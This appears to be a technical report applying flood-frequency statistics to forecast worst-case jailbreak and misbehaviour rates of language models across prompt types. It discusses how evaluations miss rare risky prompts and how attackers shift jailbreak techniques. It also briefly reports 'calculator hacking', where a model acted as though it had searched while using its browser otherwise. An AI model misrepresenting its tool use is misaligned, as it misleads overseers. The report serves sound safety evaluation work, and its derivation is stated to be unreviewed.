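Jones and colleagues fit one straight line to the highest elicitation scores, which treats all prompts as draws from one distribution, much as a single flood curve treats annual peaks. If each prompt type has its own straight line, the highest score in a deployment follows the TCEV, the distribution that Rossi and colleagues derived for Italian rivers. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) mentions large language models and peak river flows together as extrapolation problems. The derivation below combines the assumptions behind the two methods. It is original to this report, and nobody has reviewed it.

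### Two prompt types give a TCEV

Suppose one type makes up a share w of the n prompts in a deployment. Above some starting score u, the fraction of its prompts that score higher than ψ is

S(ψ) = exp(−a(ψ − u)).

The log survival of this type is then a straight line that falls by a for each unit of score. The deployment contains about nw prompts of the type, so the expected number that score above ψ is

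nw·exp(−a(ψ − u)) = λe^(−ψ/θ), where θ = 1/a and λ = nw·e^(au).

If the prompts are independent and high scores are rare, the number above ψ nearly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is exp(−λe^(−ψ/θ)). For two types, the product rule gives the chance that no prompt scores above ψ:

F(ψ) = exp(−λ₁e^(−ψ/θ₁) − λ₂e^(−ψ/θ₂)).

This is the formula for the annual flood peak, with a whole deployment in place of a year. It holds for scores above both starting scores. A score of zero corresponds to an elicitation probability of 1/e, or about 0.37. If the line extends that far, λ is the expected number of prompts of that type with an elicitation probability above 0.37.

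Doubling the deployment's size doubles both λs but leaves both θs unchanged. So as deployments grow, the type with the larger θ, whose line falls less steeply, produces more and more of the highest scores, however small its share.

The conditions that Dell'Aira and colleagues give for adding flood rates also apply to prompt types, so a prompt that combines two jailbreak techniques needs its own type, as rain-on-snow floods do.

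Risky prompts may also arrive in bursts. If they come in batches of 50 variants from one user, an average of 100 risky prompts per deployment means an average of two batches, and about 14% of deployments would have none. If the prompts instead arrived independently, at the same average, a deployment with none would be practically impossible.

### One risky prompt in 10,000

In this invented example, a model will receive a million prompts of two types:

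- Common prompts have survival exp(−6(ψ + 3.5)) above a score of −3.5.
- Risky prompts make up one prompt in 10,000 and have survival exp(−1.5(ψ + 2)) above a score of −2, so each has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,600.

In TCEV terms, θ is 1/6 for the common type and 2/3 for the risky one. For the whole deployment, λ is about 0.0008 for common prompts and 5 for risky ones. The table gives the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, calculated first from the common line alone and then from both types. The last column gives the risky type's share of the prompts above the true level.

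| One prompt in | Common line extended | Both types (true) | Risky type's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.71 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.93 | over 99.9% |

About 90% of tests with 1,000 prompts contain no risky prompt. In those tests, the ten highest scores all come from common prompts, and even a perfect fit to the common line gives a forecast of about 0.04 for the worst elicitation probability in deployment, when the true level is about 0.71. The evaluator couldn't detect the error from the test, because the common scores do lie on a straight line.

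In most of the other 10% of tests, the ten highest scores come from one risky prompt and nine common ones, and the risky prompt usually scores highest. That one prompt largely determines the slope. If the nine common scores are typical, the forecast is about 0.63 when the risky prompt's score is at the lower quartile for its type and 0.98 when it is at the upper quartile. So an evaluator who repeated the whole test would usually get a forecast near 0.04 and occasionally a much higher one.

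The two types also differ in how many failures they produce. If the model gives one answer to each of the million prompts, the 999,900 common prompts cause about 0.5 failures on average and the 100 risky ones about 6.6. A forecast based only on the common prompts would give a 42% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is over 99.9%.

### Testing the risky type separately

Suppose the evaluator knows about the risky type and collects 1,000 test prompts of that type alone. The deployment will contain about 100 risky prompts, so the relevant level is the score that one risky prompt in 100 exceeds. About ten of the 1,000 test prompts score above that level, so the evaluator can read its value, 0.71, from the ranked scores without extrapolating.

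With ten prompts above the level, being off by one standard error in either direction would give 0.65 or 0.76. The actual worst prompt also varies by chance. In 90% of deployments, its elicitation probability would be between 0.49 and 0.95.

An unsorted test would need about ten million prompts to include 1,000 risky ones. Sampling risky prompts separately also reduces the number of answers needed to measure the scores. The highest-scoring risky prompts fail most of the time, so a few dozen answers each are enough. In an unsorted test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest-scoring common prompt fails about once in five million answers, so measuring its score by repeated sampling would be impractical.

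But the evaluator also has to know how common the risky type will be. If its true share is one in 100,000, the deployment contains ten risky prompts and the level is about 0.20, while a share of one in 1,000 gives a level of about 0.93. The uncertainty from not knowing the share is much larger than the sampling error from testing 1,000 risky prompts, and testing more of them would not reduce it.

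Estimating the share of risky prompts requires labelled prompts but no answers from the new model. About ten of 100,000 past conversations would be risky, which is enough to estimate the share to within about a third. That uncertainty gives a range of 0.64 to 0.75 for the worst-query level.

Labelling has to be very accurate for a type this rare. Suppose a classifier catches every risky prompt but also flags one common prompt in 1,000. It would flag 11 prompts in 10,000, so the estimated share would be 11 times the true share. An evaluator who wrote the risky test prompts by hand but took the share from this classifier would forecast about 0.93.

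If the evaluator instead drew the test prompts from the flagged conversations, the two errors would cancel, because only one flagged prompt in 11 would be truly risky in both the test and the deployment. Using the same definition for the share and the test sample therefore matters more than having a perfect definition. The evaluator would still learn less from each prompt, because 1,000 flagged prompts would include only about 90 risky ones.

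### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have compared one pooled tail with separate tails for different prompt types. Several recent studies show that failure rates differ greatly between groups of prompts, but most report average rates or results for single prompts instead of tails.

Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, they found disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 assistant turns and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7. These are rates for kinds of failure rather than kinds of prompt, so the lower rate for self-harm could mean that the model handles prompts about self-harm more safely or that fewer users send them.

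They also report results for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that caused failures in the past. The table compares the two sets of results for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | Ordinary traffic | Challenging Prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.014% | 16.9% | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 0.004% | 1.3% | about 350 |
| Harassment | 0.063% | 21.0% | about 330 |
| Hate | 0.039% | 5.7% | about 150 |
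| Sexual content | 0.110% | 6.7% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.011% | 0.0% | – |
| Extremism | 0.005% | 0.0% | – |

The ratios are rough because the two measurements may have used different graders. Still, in five of these seven categories, the selected prompts produced failures tens to thousands of times as often as ordinary ones. In the last two, ordinary traffic produced failures but the selected prompts produced none, so even a set of prompts known to be difficult can miss the ones that make a new model fail.

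High failure rates on difficult prompts don't directly give a deployment rate, because nobody knows what share of traffic those prompts represent. Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to estimate how to convert one rate to the other for each behaviour. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, while replaying past conversations predicted 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4. Replaying conversations was more accurate in six of nine categories.

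Jones and colleagues come closest to comparing tail slopes, in an example where two models wrote attack prompts against the same target. The most effective prompt from Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the most effective one from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the gap grew with the number of prompts. The source of a prompt can therefore affect the slope as well as the level. But this is only one example, and the researchers kept the two sources separate, so it doesn't show what would happen if a single line had to fit both.

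*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows that rewording a harmful question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without changing its meaning or trying to defeat the model's safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and to 61% of the worst rewrites.

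The researchers then pooled all 7,725 rewrites, assigned 30% at random to a test set and used them to predict the worst prompt among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but they are weak evidence about missing types. Each question had 25 rewrites, so the chance that a given question had none in the test set was about 1 in 7,500. Holding out whole questions, or whole topics, would have been a harder test.

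Eshra and colleagues searched for artificial prompts that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. Prompts that passed the provider's safety filter were a minority overall but made up most of the severe cases. The filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the original distribution but only about 30% in the last stage of the search, where the answers were longest.

A direct test of pooled against separate tails would require little new data. A researcher could take the queries that Jones and colleagues generated for different substances and mix them in unequal shares, so that some substances were rare in the test. The researcher could then fit one line to the pooled scores, fit a separate line for each substance and combine these with the product rule, and compare both forecasts with the measured scores of the remaining queries. A control with artificially identical types would show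 how much of any difference comes from the product rule's upward bias.

### The flood lessons that hold

When hydrologists sort floods by cause, they use storm tracks, snow data or dates, not flood size. Evaluators should likewise label prompts before scoring them. The Challenging Prompts category is defined by past results, roughly like a category of "large floods". It is useful for checking known weaknesses, but it doesn't identify what the prompts have in common, so an evaluator can't use it to generate more of them or predict when they will become frequent.

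Choosing prompt types after looking at the scores is also risky because a second component can fit well without representing a second cause, as on the Orari River. A bend in the plotted scores is therefore weak evidence of a second type of prompt unless something other than the scores supports it.

For prompts, as for floods, a good fit to the common events is also weak evidence of a good fit to the tail. In the invented example, collecting more of the common prompts would make the estimate of the common slope more precise but would not make the forecast more accurate.

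No fitting method can recover a type of flood or prompt that the sample lacks. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* notes that extreme-value estimators use only the small part of a sample that is relevant to the tail. If a test includes no risky prompts, that part contains no information about them.

Sometimes the gap is known in advance. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programming traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If hidden instructions in attached files can cause failures, for example, replaying the remaining conversations would never reveal those failures. An evaluator can at least list such exclusions and test those uses separately.

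### More prompts on demand

Hydrologists have to wait for rare floods, but evaluators can generate another 1,000 prompts of a chosen type in an afternoon. This removes the main drawback of splitting a sample by type, the small groups that made the cyclone estimates on the Lehigh River so uncertain. An evaluator can make every group the same size and weight the results by each type's share of real traffic.

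*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way to sample the risky part of a distribution without defining the types first. A model's errors tend to cluster in certain regions of the input space. The method uses a small number of the model's answers to find where errors are more likely, samples more heavily there, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. It gives relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail on roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs. Plain random sampling would need about 100 million inputs to match that precision at a failure rate of 0.01%.

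A method that learns its regions can concentrate on one only after finding some sign of failure there, so it could miss a small, isolated cluster of risky inputs. With labelled types, an evaluator who suspects a particular type can sample it deliberately, even if no prompt of that type has ever failed.

Prompts produced on demand may also differ from the ones users send. Jones and colleagues warn that searching directly for failures can turn up prompts too rare to occur in deployment. Suppose an evaluator uses an optimised set of jailbreaks to estimate the tail for all jailbreaks, and uses real traffic to estimate the share of prompts that are jailbreaks. The forecast will be too high if most real users copy older, weaker jailbreaks, and could be too low if skilled attackers write better ones than the evaluator did. Using real prompts of the right type, where enough exist, avoids part of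 this problem.

Extra data doesn't justify splitting prompts into an unlimited number of types either. With twenty prompt types and only ten top scores for each, the tail estimates would be noisy, and the heaviest would dominate the forecast and probably make it too high, as can happen with flood types. This bias largely disappears when the evaluator has enough prompts of each type to read the deployment level directly, as with the 1,000 risky prompts.

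### Attackers, unsettled types and unknown ones

A gauge records the mix of floods that the climate produced, but an evaluator has to choose the mix of prompts, and the estimated failure rate depends on that choice. When Eshra and colleagues changed their artificial prompts but not the model, some estimated failure rates changed by a factor of nearly 60. They conclude that a model has no single failure rate independent of its prompts.

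The mix of ordinary traffic may be fairly stable from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and then on conversations from its own period, keeping the simulation otherwise the same. The largest difference in any category was about a factor of 2.5. In the invented example, an error of that size in the share would put the level between 0.53 and 0.83, a much less serious effect than that of a tenfold error.

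We can't use that stability to predict how attackers will behave. Unlike storms, attackers search for weaknesses, and they share the prompts that work. A jailbreak may go from one prompt in 100,000 this week to one in 1,000 next week after someone posts it on a forum. If the developer then blocks it, attackers will move to other techniques. They can change λ by sending risky prompts more often and θ by writing more effective ones.

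Analysts can manage a changing rate if they can predict it. Dell'Aira and colleagues showed that the relation between return period and average recurrence interval still holds when the rate of floods varies over time, as long as analysts account for the variation in both quantities. An evaluator could similarly add up the expected number of risky prompts over each week of a deployment. But the popularity of a jailbreak can change in a day, whereas climate trends usually develop over years or decades.

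For deliberate attacks, it may be better for the evaluator to estimate how many attempts a determined attacker can make, and calculate the level for that number, than to forecast the share. In the example, ten attempts with independently chosen risky prompts correspond to a level of 0.20, 100 to 0.71 and 1,000 to 0.93. These figures don't depend on how many harmless prompts other users send. A limit on attempts per account would enter the calculation directly, although attackers may open several accounts.

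Prompt types also lack the physical basis of flood types. Snowmelt floods have a short tail because of the heat needed to melt snow, so a hydrologist can expect a short tail on a new river before seeing any data. Nobody has a comparable theory of why one kind of prompt should have a slope of 6 and another 1.5. An evaluator could sort the same prompts by topic, language, jailbreak technique, length or the tools available to the model, and each choice might give different tails.

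The rewriting experiment suggests that topic alone is a poor basis for defining prompt types. After the question about xenophobic attitudes was rewritten, Phi-4's responses went from almost always safe to harmful one time in five, although the topic and the request stayed the same. Types based on how a prompt works, such as hiding a request in a story, may predict risk better, but a technique that works on one model may fail on the next. An evaluator may therefore have to check the types again for every new model, whereas a hydrologist can reuse the distinction between snowmelt and rain for a century.

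Some types will be unknown when the evaluator designs the test. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour. They calculated that the audit had at least a 95% chance of finding every new kind that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 turns, assuming that there were no more than ten such kinds and that the audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times.

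The audit sets an upper limit on how frequent an unknown failure can be, much as evidence from the terrace beside the Arkansas River set one on the size of past floods. The limit is loose for a large deployment, since a behaviour just below it would still occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion turns. The assumption that the audit notices every behaviour that occurs ten times is also largely untested, because the researchers know of only one new kind of misalignment that it could have caught in the releases they studied.

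That one was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues say that replaying earlier conversations would have revealed it, but they warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on new abilities or tools. No user could have asked an earlier model to use a tool it didn't have, so past prompts contain no examples to sample.

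### Probabilities stop at 1

An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, whereas a flood can always be larger than the last one. In the invented example, going from a million prompts to ten million raises the worst level only from 0.71 to 0.93, and adding more prompts can't raise it much further. If the forecast is 0.71, the true value can be at most 1.4 times as high. The exact shape of the tail therefore matters less near the limit of 1 than it does when estimating floods for a dam, where a heavier tail keeps raising the estimate.

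The worst-query level can't exceed 1, but the expected number of failures keeps growing with the number of prompts. With one answer per prompt, ten million prompts would produce about 71 failures in the example, compared with about 7 for one million. For a very large deployment, the worst-query level may be close to 1 whatever the developer does, so the expected number of failures is more useful. That number depends on each type's share of prompts and its average elicitation probability, so the evaluator still needs separate samples for each type but doesn't have to find the single worst prompt.

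The limit at 1 also affects measurement. The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to scores, and elicitation probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have scores of 4.6 and 6.9, which are far apart. But 100 sampled answers can't reliably distinguish these probabilities, and if all 100 show the unwanted behaviour, the estimated score is infinite. A bend in such scores could therefore come from the number of answers sampled rather than from a second prompt type.

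Higher floods generally do more damage, so a flood curve gives some indication of consequences as well as frequency. An elicitation probability measures only how often a prompt produces a behaviour, not how harmful that behaviour is. A prompt that makes a model use an offensive word every time has an elicitation probability of 1, but one that produces working instructions for a chemical weapon once in 1,000 attempts may be far more dangerous. An evaluator who pools the two behaviours would rank the first prompt higher, so each kind of harm also needs its own tail.
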